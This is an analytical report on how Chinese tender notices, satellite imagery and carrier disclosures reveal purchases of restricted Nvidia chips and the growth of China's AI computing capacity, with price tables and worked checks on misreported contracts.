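A purchase notice for a new chip shows that someone in China could get it by that date. The H100 went on sale worldwide in late 2022, and Tsinghua had bought two by December 2023. The H200 came out in 2024. In June 2025 a state-run institute in Hefei tendered for a server with eight of them, and the earliest military-linked request Bloomberg reported is from the same month. The gap was about a year for both chips, but two chips are too few to establish a rule.

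A tender for a chip does not prove that any seller has it. A paper published in November 2025 is firmer evidence for the H200, because researchers from several Shanghai and Guangzhou institutions used four H200s to train the model it describes. Two months later, suppliers to Northwestern Polytechnical University were renting out eight-chip H200 servers. The H200 was therefore available to Chinese universities in small numbers by late 2025, before the United States began to license exports.

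Most of the sellers are little known. In 2024 Reuters found neither Nvidia nor any of its approved retailers among the suppliers. Reuters couldn't find contact details for the October 2026 seller, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

In July 2026, the news magazine The Wire China reported what looks like a different result. It compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with a database of procurement records, and found that 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply Entity List members or military buyers, including five of the Seven Sons and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan.

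The two findings are compatible because the records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products, and the export controls have never covered Nvidia's cheaper hardware. The Wire China also counted buyers whose names the official data conceal, reasoning that these are usually sensitive state bodies. Its result is good evidence that Nvidia's partners have military customers but weak evidence that they sell those customers restricted chips.

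### What a restricted chip costs

The notices are most useful for prices, because a small order for one kind of chip needs no formula beyond a division.

| Chip | Date | Buyer or developer | Chips | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | December 2023 | Shandong Artificial Intelligence Institute | 5 | 58,000 |
| A100 | January 2026 | A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 | 80,800 |
| A100 | 2026 | Wuhan University of Technology | 4 | 86,000 |
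| A800 | April 2026 | Beihang University | 4 | 122,250 |
| H100 | September 2026 | Shenzhen University | 3 | 256,600 |
| H200 | October 2025, project filing | Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology | 1,024 | 300,000 |
| H200 | 2026, price ceiling | Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine | 8 | 463,000 |
| H200 | 4 September 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 | 398,000 |
| H200 | 21 October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 | 437,350 |

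AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported the September purchase and found that neither of the university's notices was still accessible by 12 November. The price of an H200 rose by 10% in the 47 days between the notices, which is too small a change to count as a trend, given how much the prices of similar chips vary. For example, Beihang paid about 40% more for an A800 than Wuhan University of Technology paid for an A100, although the A800 is an A100 with slower links. The A100 came with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and the reports don't give the version.

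The longer comparison is more convincing. Xiaogan Yunqi's 2025 filing budgets 307 million yuan for 128 servers for China Unicom, or about 300,000 yuan per chip, assuming eight chips a server. That figure includes the rest of the hardware, so it should be higher than the price of a bare chip, yet a year later Northwestern Polytechnical paid 46% more for the chips alone. Xiaogan Yunqi may have budgeted too little or expected a bulk discount, but some of the increase is probably real. After the American approval in December 2025, Chinese customs held H200s at the border, and resellers priced eight-chip servers at 50% above the official Chinese list price, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

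Comparisons should also use yuan, because news agencies apply different exchange rates. Reuters converts the October purchase to $123,000 and AFP to $131,200.

Even at the October price, the H200 was cheap for its speed. EconoTimes reports that the university bought the PCIe version, a card that plugs into an ordinary server and is about a sixth slower than the standard H200. The October price therefore works out to roughly 520,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, against up to 1.26 million for the supernodes in China Telecom's November tender. That tender price includes servers and fast links, so the real difference is smaller, but it still helps to explain why universities look for Nvidia chips.

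The two January rental contracts work out at about 7,900 yuan per H200 a month, between the 6,780 for an H100 in Guangxi's draft tender and the 14,300 for what is probably a B200 in Qinghai's. A separate notice lists an Nvidia H800, which has the H100's computing speed, at 10 yuan an hour for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, or about 7,300 yuan for a month of continuous use. These prices are close enough to give some support for estimating a rental's size from its price, at least for Nvidia chips.

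In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school paid as much for an H200 as it would have cost to rent one for 55 months at 7,900 yuan a month. The school may have wanted to keep data on campus, or had money it could spend only on equipment. The purchase shows that buyers of one or two chips don't always choose the cheapest way to get computing power.

### Does an award mean that the chips arrived?

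In January 2024, Reuters gave two reasons to treat these purchases as completed. Many of the tenders required suppliers to deliver and install the equipment before being paid, and most of the universities later published notices that the transaction was complete. The notices are much stronger evidence than the payment terms.

Payment after installation gives a supplier a reason to deliver, and some buyers add a penalty. Xi'an Jiaotong University pays nothing for its 27-million-yuan AI cluster until the machines pass acceptance, and the winning bidder must deposit 1 million yuan before signing. Such terms make a default expensive but don't rule it out, especially when a small reseller has to find banned chips within the university's 30-day delivery period. A record of the payment would prove delivery, but these records are rarely public.

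The terms are also not universal. Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine would pay 30% on signing, up to 1.11 million yuan at the price ceiling, and the other 70% within 20 working days of acceptance. It would require no performance deposit, so a supplier could receive the first payment without delivering anything, although the university could still sue.

In November 2026, Reuters also pointed out that Chinese law requires buyers, before announcing a winner, to check that the supplier can fulfil the order. But this check comes before delivery, and its reliability depends on the documents the supplier provides.

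A completion notice settles the matter. Chongqing University published a tender for one A100 in December 2023, and a notice recorded its delivery in January 2024. Without such a notice, an award to a named seller at a stated price probably led to a delivery, and a tender alone proves only demand. The studies differ on this point:

- Bloomberg counted requests.
- C4ADS marks which of its examples had reached an award. Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800s had not.
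- The Wire China warns that awards don't show delivery.
- Baptista, who reported for Reuters in March 2026 that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips, kept apart two more whose purchases he couldn't confirm.

Northwestern Polytechnical University's October notice records an award for H200 chips, but EconoTimes found nothing in it about delivery or where the cards came from. An earlier result notice from the university, *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Experimental Computer Procurement Project* (2025), has fields for the supplier, its address, the price, the model and the quantity. Those fields are enough to work out the price of a chip, but they don't show whether it arrived.

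### Why the purchases can't measure capacity

The purchases in the Reuters and AFP reports of November 2026 total 22 chips, or about 12 H100-equivalents, and 4.1 million yuan, which is less than the ceiling price of one server in China Telecom's November tender. The 26 records include purchases that Reuters did not describe, but even a much larger sample would add up to little computing capacity. If each of the roughly 100 A100 tenders in the January 2024 study had been for a full eight-chip server, they would have totalled about 800 chips, or about 250 H100-equivalents. The research firm TrendForce estimated at the time that training a model like OpenAI's GPT took more than 30,000 A100s.

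Small totals in the notices don't mean that few restricted chips are in China. Reuters noted in its April 2024 study that the databases it used cover only a fraction of state purchases, and private companies don't have to publish theirs. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The alleged amount is nearly 1,500 times the value of the chips in the C4ADS study. A national total extrapolated from the public notices would therefore be meaningless.

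A purchase may not add to China's total computing capacity either, since a reseller may have taken the chip from another Chinese server. Chongqing University required that its A100 be new and not removed from another machine, which suggests that used chips were common.

Rentals are weaker evidence of data-centre capacity in China than purchases, because the records give almost no information about where the servers are. Northwestern Polytechnical's five rental contracts covered at least 56 chips, more than twice as many as all the purchases in the two November reports. Some of the servers may be abroad, in which case the contracts would give the university computing power without adding any to China's data centres. Bloomberg reports that some national-security officials regard leases of chips outside China as a massive flaw in the American rules.

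### Does the small scale matter?

In response to these reports, Nvidia argued in April 2024 that the servers in the tenders had been exported and widely available before the restrictions, and were a "negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". The claim about earlier exports is plausible for the A100 and A800, which Nvidia could once sell freely in China. It can't explain the H200, which the United States controlled from the start and began to license for China only in 2026.

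A few of the newest purchases could nevertheless involve chips that entered China legally. Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress on 14 July 2026 that a small number of licensed H200 sales had gone through. A licensed buyer could have resold some of the chips, although the licence conditions forbid passing them to military users.

By 2026 Nvidia was arguing that China's armed forces didn't need its chips. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that China had millions of domestic chips, and called it "silly" to imagine its armed forces depending on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Nvidia told The Wire China that joining its partner network doesn't mean receiving its products. The Chinese embassy in Washington didn't address the individual purchases. It told Bloomberg that China opposes the politicisation of trade and technology, and told The Wire China that the United States had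 used national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly.

Those who see a military danger mostly accept that the quantities are small, but argue that some military work needs very few chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said that one eight-chip server is research-lab scale, but enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Northwestern Polytechnical rented eight-chip servers for its cybersecurity school to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning. The records contain no stated military purpose, and universities everywhere do the same work for civilian research. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s is a clearer case, since it planned to use them with Chinese language models to study how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors.

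Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a former State Department official, disputes Nvidia's claim about need. He told Bloomberg that the PLA wants Nvidia chips because nobody matches their quality and there are too few Huawei chips to bid on. His point about quality is stronger, because Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million Ascend chips, and a shortage alone would hardly stop a military laboratory from getting eight. Many PLA documents also require domestic technology, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, which suggests that the units asking for Nvidia chips are exceptions.

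McFaul and Bresnick also argue that the PLA could benefit from a private company's Nvidia cluster without buying any chips itself. PLA units have asked for systems built on DeepSeek's models to translate documents, control groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations, and DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. A private company's cluster would not appear in military or university tenders.

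## What the notices leave out and how they are misread

Private companies' clusters, such as the one DeepSeek used to train its models, are the largest gap in the tender record. Huawei's sales give a rough idea of its size. In September 2026 China Review News reported, in *華為發布新一代AI算力基礎設施*, that more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes were in commercial use at internet companies, carriers, banks, manufacturers and other customers. By then China Mobile's national tenders had covered 10,048 supernode cards, enough for about 26 machines of 384 chips, or less than 3% of the reported number. Anyone who read only the carriers' national notices would therefore have missed nearly all the supernodes. These figures don't give the private share, because the 1,000 may include smaller machines and some went to state buyers through other tenders.

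The gap may widen because many future investors in the national computing network will have no duty to publish what they buy. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* quotes Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a government research body, who expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the network in 2026–2030, mostly "social investment" (社会投资). That term usually means money from outside government budgets, though it can include state companies' own funds.

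Private firms appear in the notices as sellers. In 2022, Alibaba Cloud won a 25-million-yuan contract from Fudan University for a general computing platform. The award notice lists the software and server models Alibaba Cloud supplied, but contains nothing about the servers in Alibaba's own data centres.

### Purchases without an open tender

Public buyers can also buy without an open invitation. In an invited tender (邀请招标), the buyer writes to at least three suppliers it has chosen. If the law requires a tender for the project, the buyer must still publish the candidates for the award after the bidding, which is when outsiders first learn of the purchase.

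A single-source purchase has no competing bids. Government buyers must announce these purchases, and the standard award form has a field for the people who handled them. State companies mostly follow their own rules for purchases they don't have to put out to tender, so outsiders can't count on finding a notice.

Small purchases often appear only on the buyer's website. In December 2024 Shenzhen's social insurance fund office invited quotes for a year of "domestic" AI computing, with a budget of 180,000 yuan, and gave suppliers a week to answer. The Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, posted a 2025 contract to rent graphics processors for one month, so the rental can be over before a researcher finds the document.

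Some of these minor notices are important. A company in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, asked for quotes to maintain an AI cluster it had already built. According to its requirements document, the machines are in Guizhou province, hundreds of kilometres away, and the cluster was about to go through acceptance, a step that most buyers of AI servers never announce. A search for server purchases would miss this notice, and a researcher who went by the buyer's address would put the cluster in the wrong province.

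Tender notices can miss orders placed under framework agreements. Shenzhen's Finance Bureau (2024) lists servers among the goods that city bodies buy through such agreements in 2025 and 2026, so these bodies can order servers without a new tender. Shanghai's government procurement cloud platform publishes the models and unit prices that its framework suppliers offer, but no quantities, so the list cannot be used to estimate capacity. Its prices can also mislead. It includes a Lenovo server with room for ten graphics processors at 4,500 yuan, but a single data-centre processor costs many times that, so the price probably covers a bare machine to which the buyer adds parts.

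### Secrecy and concealed names

When buyers use the exemptions for state and commercial secrets, there may be no notice. Other notices appear in the official data with the buyer's name concealed, as with the purchasers that The Wire China calls "redacted entities". A researcher can still date such a purchase and often learn its price and seller, but can't locate it or tell whether two notices come from the same buyer.

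A seller's name also may not show its links to other companies. The Wire China found that the website of Changkuai Computing, an Nvidia partner, uses a registration number belonging to Hygon, a Chinese chip company on the Entity List. This doesn't prove common ownership, but anyone sorting awards by supplier name would miss the connection.

Stock-exchange documents contain some of the information missing from the tender record. The Wire China used a securities filing to identify a 1.1-billion-yuan contract, signed in November 2025, for the newly founded server company Maginfra to supply IT equipment to a listed arm of the state-owned China Development Bank.

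### Access limits and removed notices

Registration is the best-documented barrier to foreign readers. Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine sought a server with eight H200-class processors, but the public summary of its tender lists only one computing system, one scheduling platform, one switch and one integration service. To get the full documents, suppliers must register and log in to the region's procurement platform, which probably shuts out most foreign readers. The platform published the university's draft in advance, and it contains the technical requirements, so the draft can be more useful to an outsider than the final notice.

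There is little public evidence on whether the portals also block foreign internet addresses, and foreign journalists evidently do read the notices. Some use stored copies instead of the portals. The Wire China, for example, searched the records held by WireScreen, a commercial database.

Stored copies also preserve notices that are later deleted. On 11 November 2026, Reuters reported on Northwestern Polytechnical University's Nvidia purchases. The next day, AFP found that two of the university's notices, which its reporters had previously seen, were no longer accessible. AFP asked the university for comment, but AFP's report contains no reply.

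The timing suggests that the university withdrew the notices because of the coverage, although routine website maintenance could also explain their removal. The duty to keep notices traceable for ten years applies to the official tender platforms, so a university may not be breaking any rule by deleting a page from its own site.

Deletions do harm out of proportion to their number, because buyers have most reason to remove the notices that foreign researchers most want. Buyers have also had longer to remove old notices than new ones, so a researcher who counts several years of purchases in a single day may overestimate their growth.

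Researchers therefore need to save each notice when they find it, with its annexes, web address and date. Fudan University's site has a printout of a 2022 award notice, with a header showing the notice's address on the Finance Ministry's site and the date it was printed. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, records similar details in its translations of official documents. Its translation of a notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) gives the source site, the drafting date (18 February) and the publication date (20 February). A tender's timeline starts on the publication date.

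### The Guangming contract

People can misread even a notice that is public, complete and easy to find. In early 2026, a contract for a computing platform in Shenzhen's Guangming district led to four incompatible accounts.

United Daily News described the award notice, which appeared on the Finance Ministry's procurement site. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, gave a price of 155 million yuan ($22 million) and a computing speed. *China Mobile отказалась от ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и закупила аналоги Huawei* (2026), on the Russian site Ferra.ru, reported that China Mobile had turned down Nvidia and bought Huawei's equivalents. Chen's *歷史性轉折！中國三大電信商棄輝達AI晶片 中國移動首次大規模採購華為昇藤910B*, on the Taiwanese financial site Anue, was the most dramatic version, with a headline announcing a "historic turning point".

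| Account | China Mobile's role | Hardware | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Daily News | Supplier, about 150 million yuan | Huawei storage at 44.598 million yuan, a service platform, security systems | No number of cards |
| TechNode | Supplier, 155 million yuan | Ascend 910C cards, Huawei storage | 160 EFLOPS (FP16) |
| Ferra.ru | Buyer, about $22 million | Ascend 910C cards, Huawei storage | Not given |
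| Chen | Buyer, $22 million | Ascend 910B chips, Huawei Atlas 800 servers | 1,800 chips and 200 servers in three provinces |

China Mobile's Guangdong company won the contract, so it is the supplier, and the capacity belongs to the Guangming platform. The site that published the notice is further evidence of this, because it serves government bodies and public institutions, while China Mobile posts its own purchases elsewhere. The tender banned imported products, so the contract is not evidence that China Mobile decided to give up Nvidia. Ferra.ru is right only in that a contractor has to buy Huawei's equipment before delivering it.

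The figure of 160 EFLOPS can't be right. An Ascend 910C reaches about 0.8 PFLOPS at FP16, so the platform would need 200,000 cards. China Mobile paid roughly 377,000 yuan a card, with tax, for supernodes later in 2026. At that price, the 200,000 cards would cost about 75 billion yuan, almost 500 times the value of the contract. They would also draw about 320 megawatts.

Other official figures make the number look just as unlikely. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that Peng Cheng Laboratory planned a 910C machine of up to 16 EFLOPS, which the lab's director expected would probably be the largest AI computing platform in the world. The Guangming platform would be ten times larger. The city of Beijing is aiming for 200 EFLOPS in total by 2027, according to the *Newsletter Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* (2026) from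 the Beijing office of Italy's trade agency (ITA).

The most likely explanation is that someone wrote exa for peta. A speed of 160 PFLOPS would need exactly 200 cards, or 25 ordinary servers, which would cost about 75 million yuan. The storage system would bring the total to about 120 million, leaving about 35 million for software, security and installation. These figures fit the contract well but don't prove that the unit was wrong.

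The contract may also include no AI chips. According to United Daily News, the money pays for a system that pools AI servers and divides them among users, along with security and backup storage. Guangming Laboratory, a research institute in the district, had already shown four Huawei clusters in use in 2025, so the new platform might mainly manage existing machines. If all the money left after storage went on AI cards, it would buy at most about 290. The contract could therefore add between zero and about 230 PFLOPS, and a cautious count should record zero until the full item list or a later document confirms that servers are included.

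Chen's version fits the notice worst. If the 1,800 chips are inside the 200 servers, each server holds nine, but Huawei's AI servers normally hold eight. The contract would come to only about 86,000 yuan a chip, less than a third of what China Mobile paid per card in 2024. A separate contract for the same sum is possible, but nothing in the notice supports the three provinces. The contract also would not have been China Mobile's first move to Chinese chips. As MLex reported, the company's 2025–2026 tender already had a package tied to Ascend, and it was using Biren chips in Hohhot and working with Cambricon in Harbin.

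### Four checks

The errors in the Guangming reports suggest four checks, in the order in which a reader can usually make them:

1. **Who is buying?** A carrier's name in a notice can belong to either side. The Pudong cloud contract, for example, also has China Mobile as the seller.
2. **What is on the item list?** A title with "computing power" in it can cover storage, software or maintenance.
3. **What is the unit?** Chinese notices sometimes write speeds in words. A PFLOPS is 千万亿次 a second and an EFLOPS is 百亿亿次, which are easy to confuse in translation.
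4. **Do price and capacity agree?** Dividing one by the other takes a few seconds and would have caught the worst Guangming error.

The item list can also be misleading. Fudan University's 2022 award has a single row, with the brand "Dell etc.", the model "PowerEdge R840 etc.", a quantity of 1 and a price of 6.928 million yuan. The row obviously covers a whole platform, but read literally it records the purchase of one server. A computing project in Longgang is much better documented, because its requirements separate AI servers from ordinary ones and list three kinds of switch.

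The last check is the price per PFLOPS. A 910C bought in 2026 cost very roughly 480,000 yuan per PFLOPS at FP16, while the Guangming figure implies less than 1,000 yuan. Renting can't explain the difference, because Guangxi's government cloud tender has a ceiling of about 118,000 yuan per PFLOPS for three years of service, even using a sparse figure that doubles the stated speed. The price per card rose by about 70% between summer and autumn 2026, so the check is too crude to catch small errors, but it will catch an error of a factor of a thousand.

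### How much do open tenders show?

Global Times concludes from China Telecom's November tender that the best way to judge China's technology is to look at what companies buy, which suppliers win and how the products perform. It argues that "the information is there for anyone willing to look" and that foreign talk of smuggled chips ignores this record.

The argument for using tenders as evidence is strongest for the state carriers. China Telecom published the number of servers, a price ceiling, a contract period and performance requirements before it had chosen a supplier. American cloud companies don't publish their server orders in this way, so outsiders can see more of this part of China's build-out than of the American equivalent.

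Tender records are weaker evidence about chip suppliers, because the winners are server makers and the chip designer may not be named. Huawei, for instance, didn't bid in China Telecom's June tender, which its partners dominated. Kunlunxin's part in supplying China Mobile became public through the company's own statement. Performance is even harder to establish, since buyers rarely publish test results. Global Times took the details of the tender from CWW, a telecom trade outlet, and the Guangming reports show how much the press can get wrong when it retells a notice.

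On smuggling, Global Times has a good point about scale. Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 is 60 times the 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips that US officials thought were in China in 2025. An industry of that size can't depend mainly on a few resellers. But some companies and laboratories can use smuggled chips, and the carriers' tenders are no evidence against that. The open notices contain some of the best evidence of restricted chips in China. Two of them disappeared after foreign reporters wrote about them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone who looks can find the information.

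### Does publicity change what buyers write?

Buyers and bidders have reasons to make their purchases look Chinese. One is the Xinchuang list, which Tom's Hardware covers in *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. The Shenzhen social insurance office put "domestic" in the title of its notice and asked for an NPU without naming a chip.

In a bid posted on Guangxi's procurement platform, the bidder certifies that several AI servers, including models from Shenzhou Kuntai and H3C, are domestic products under a 2025 State Council rule. The bidder lists the factories and their addresses, but leaves the template's words "prescribed ratio" where the share of Chinese components should be and "key components" where those components should be named, perhaps because the government had not yet set the standard for servers. The declaration therefore shows who assembled the machines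 but not where the accelerators came from.

The Wire China found some tenders that asked for Nvidia chips by name and others that asked only for specifications matching those chips. A buyer might leave out the name to hide an Nvidia purchase, or to comply with the ban on favouring one brand.

Because the notices are public, they probably overstate the share of Chinese chips in use, though nobody has measured by how much. The effect seems to have been weak for small university purchases until late 2026, judging by Northwestern Polytechnical, which named the H200 in both notices. Other universities may now be more careful about naming models. If fewer notices name a model in 2027 but just as many ask for graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory, buyers have probably changed their wording and are still seeking the same chips.

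## Checks against satellite images, company reports and official totals

Satellite images, company accounts and government statistics can provide a check on the dates and sizes drawn from tenders, because they don't depend on how a buyer words a notice or whether a university deletes one. However, each has its own errors.

### Dating and measuring a site from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres worldwide. The group finds a site through news, company statements or earlier research, and buys high-resolution images of it. It tells an AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling units with large fans, the rows of backup generators and the substation, which is often indoors in China.

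Satellite images taken over time give approximate dates for land clearing, roofing and the end of construction, but the start of operation is harder to see. At Huawei's campus near Hohhot, analysts looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the fans are turning because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside are weaker signs of operation.

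The cooling equipment gives the size, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat:

- IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.
- Chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74).

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. For chips not made by Nvidia, the factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network. If nobody has published the type of chip, the analysts infer it from who owns which chips, and assume three months between a chip's sale and its deployment.

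Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

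### Huawei's and VNET's campuses

Builders began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger campus on 8 October 2023, and the first building was running by 11 June 2025, 20 months later. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Most dates in the table are those of the satellite images, so the events may have happened earlier.

| Building | Structure complete | Running | IT power added | H100-equivalents added |
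|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | 24 February 2025, except some cooling towers | 12 May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | After 12 May 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | 7 June 2026 | 22 December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |

Building 5 gives the firmest limit on how long the last stage takes. It was not quite complete on 12 May and was running by 18 August, so fitting it out took at most 14 weeks. Building 4 took much longer. It looked nearly finished in February 2025, but a crane still stood over it in March 2026. Counting three months from the February image would have dated the building almost a year too early.

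For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that the project had made its "completion acceptance filing", a formal record that building work has ended, around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI treats the filing as the date of structural completion and adds three months for installing the servers, which puts the opening in December. But its own image from 7 June already showed a complete structure, with some construction equipment around it. Counting from June would put the opening in September, so the December estimate could be up to three months too late.

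The data-centre company VNET has a larger campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents, and speculatively lists ByteDance as the chips' owner and user. Land clearing began in March 2024. Building 1 had a finished shell in April 2025, and Epoch AI dates its opening to July. Three more buildings had opened by December, each three months after its shell was complete.

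Epoch AI assumes the same three months for every building at Ulanqab, so that figure can't confirm the lag. Horinger's Building 5 is better evidence because satellite images show it before completion and again with its fans turning.

The chip estimate for Ulanqab is also less certain than the power estimate. If all the chips are Huawei 910Cs, as Epoch AI estimates, the campus holds about 160,000 of them, a quarter of the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counts for the whole country. ByteDance may have bought that many, but the cooling units would look the same in satellite images if the halls held other chips or were partly empty.

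Huawei and VNET are not state buyers, and no server tender in the public record matches either company's campus. The two campuses together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents. The carriers' national tenders from October 2023 to November 2026 with known numbers of cards total about 101,000 H100-equivalents, and more than half of that is in tenders whose servers have not yet arrived or whose winners are not yet known.

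### From order to operation

Tenders can be matched more closely to openings for China Mobile's centres. In April 2024 the company announced that its AI centre in Hohhot had started operating, with about 20,000 cards and 6.7 EFLOPS. The 2,454 servers it bought in two test-network purchases would hold 19,632 cards, so they very probably equipped Hohhot. The centre's speed works out at 0.34 PFLOPS a card, which supports the earlier assumption that the servers used Huawei's 910B.

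China Mobile published the winners for the last 1,250 of those servers in February 2024, about two months before the opening. The Harbin centre opened at the end of August 2024 with more than 18,000 cards, three to four months after the result of the 7,994-server tender. Harbin could have received at most 28% of that order, so its opening gives a date for only the first part. Wallstreetcn reports that both centres were running by mid-2025.

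These cases suggest three different lags, depending on the building and the type of tender:

| Situation | Lag from award to operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hall ready, servers ordered at once | 2–4 months | Hohhot, Harbin |
| Hall still to be built | 1–2 years from land clearing | Horinger, Ulanqab |
| Branches order in stages | Up to 20 months | China Telecom's 2024–2025 tender, if it supplied the capacity added in 2026 |

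If China Mobile's October supernodes are one firm order, their estimated date of early March 2027 fits the first row. It is four months after the award.

Construction times vary more than installation times. VNET's eastern buildings took roughly a year each from clearing to operation. Its western ones, cleared in late 2024, were still incomplete in mid-2026 and are on course to take two years. China Mobile reports much faster construction. Its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said on 6 November 2026 that the company had built a computing hub of 170,000 square metres in Zhongwei, Ningxia, in three months and delivered its capacity in five, according to Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026). This hub could be the company's best case, and "delivered" may mean powered halls without servers.

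A lack of floor space is unlikely to delay China Mobile's autumn orders much. Chen said the company had started three gigawatt-class campuses in 2026 and expected to deliver 1.5 gigawatts. The 72,640 cards in its two autumn batches need about 130 megawatts, less than a tenth of that capacity.

Much of the rest is probably for customers. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) reports that revenue from AI data centres rose 486% in a year. Customers who rent halls usually bring their own servers, so China Mobile's building programme is poor evidence of how many servers the company will buy.

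### What the carriers say they have

The carriers publish their AI capacity twice a year, but under more than one definition. The table gives the figures in EFLOPS.

| Carrier and definition | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, self-built and rented | 61.3 | 92.5 | 112.7 | 84% |
| China Mobile, self-built only | 33.3 | – | – | – |
| China Telecom, owned and accessed | 77 | 91 | 118.8 | 54% |
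| China Telecom, owned only | 43 | 46 | 70.8 | 65% |
| China Unicom, total | 30 | – | – | – |

China Mobile gives both its end-2025 and mid-2026 totals at FP16. According to a footnote, the mid-2026 total includes rented and self-built capacity. A lower mid-2026 figure of "over 107" comes from a deputy general manager's July speech, which China Daily's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reported before the half-year results came out.

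China Telecom reports one figure for its own computing capacity and another that includes capacity it reaches through partners, and comparing one with the other across years can overstate its growth. For mid-2025, its *2025年半年度报告摘要* (2025) gives 43 EFLOPS of its own and 77 including partners. For mid-2026, its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives 70.8 and 118.8. The company's own capacity therefore grew by about 65% and the total including partners by about 54%, but comparing 43 with 118.8 would make capacity look almost three times as large.

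CNFOL makes a related mistake when it calls the 118.8 EFLOPS China Telecom's own capacity. The company owns 70.8 EFLOPS, and the November supernode tender, at about 20 EFLOPS (FP16), would raise that by about 29% if the 70.8 is also measured at FP16. China Telecom doesn't say which precision it uses.

#### Do the tenders explain the capacity?

The tenders mostly match China Mobile's self-built capacity up to mid-2025. The Hohhot purchases come to 6.7 EFLOPS, and the 7,994 servers of May 2024 add about 21.7 EFLOPS if they used 910B chips. The total of 28.4 EFLOPS is 85% of the company's self-built 33.3 EFLOPS. Local purchases and machines from before September 2023 could easily account for the rest. The match is good evidence that the card counts are roughly right, although errors could cancel out if, for example, some of the servers were not installed and the stock of old ones was larger.

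The tenders fit the next year much less well. China Mobile's total rose by 51.4 EFLOPS between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Its inference tender probably supplied 5 to 12 EFLOPS of that, depending on the chips, and the supernodes bought in April 2026 added at most another 5. The national tenders therefore explain no more than a third of the increase. The company probably rented most of the remainder or bought it through its branches, but it hasn't published a 2026 figure for self-built capacity, which would separate the two.

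China Telecom's owned capacity grew by 24.8 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. That puts its end-2025 total at 46 EFLOPS, so the company had added only 3 EFLOPS in the previous six months. *China Telecom Co Ltd 2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures*, a summary of the annual report, gives only the wider total of 91 EFLOPS.

No tender of known size matches the 24.8 EFLOPS jump, which would take about 32,000 Ascend 910Cs. The most likely source is the company's mixed server tender of October 2024. Branches could place orders under it until the end of 2025, and servers ordered near that deadline would have started running in early 2026. If that is right, the last part of the order took 15 to 20 months from award to operation. Local projects could also have supplied some of the capacity.

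### What the carriers spend

Capital spending confirms that the carriers buy late in the year. Wallstreetcn reports that China Mobile had spent 58.4 billion yuan by mid-2025, only 38.6% of its plan for the year. In March 2026 the company planned to spend 136.6 billion in 2026, 9.5% less than in 2025, according to etnet. That implies it spent about 151 billion in 2025, almost exactly as planned, and about 92.5 billion of that in the second half, nearly 60% more than in the first.

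A slow first half is thus weak evidence of falling demand for servers.

Total spending is a poor guide to AI capacity. China Telecom spent 34.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and 32.4 billion in the first half of 2026, but added far more AI capacity in the later period. Some of the money also goes on unfinished buildings and uninstalled equipment. China Telecom's total for these, called construction in progress, rose from 56.5 to 69.5 billion yuan during the first half of 2026, but that total covers the phone network as well as data centres.

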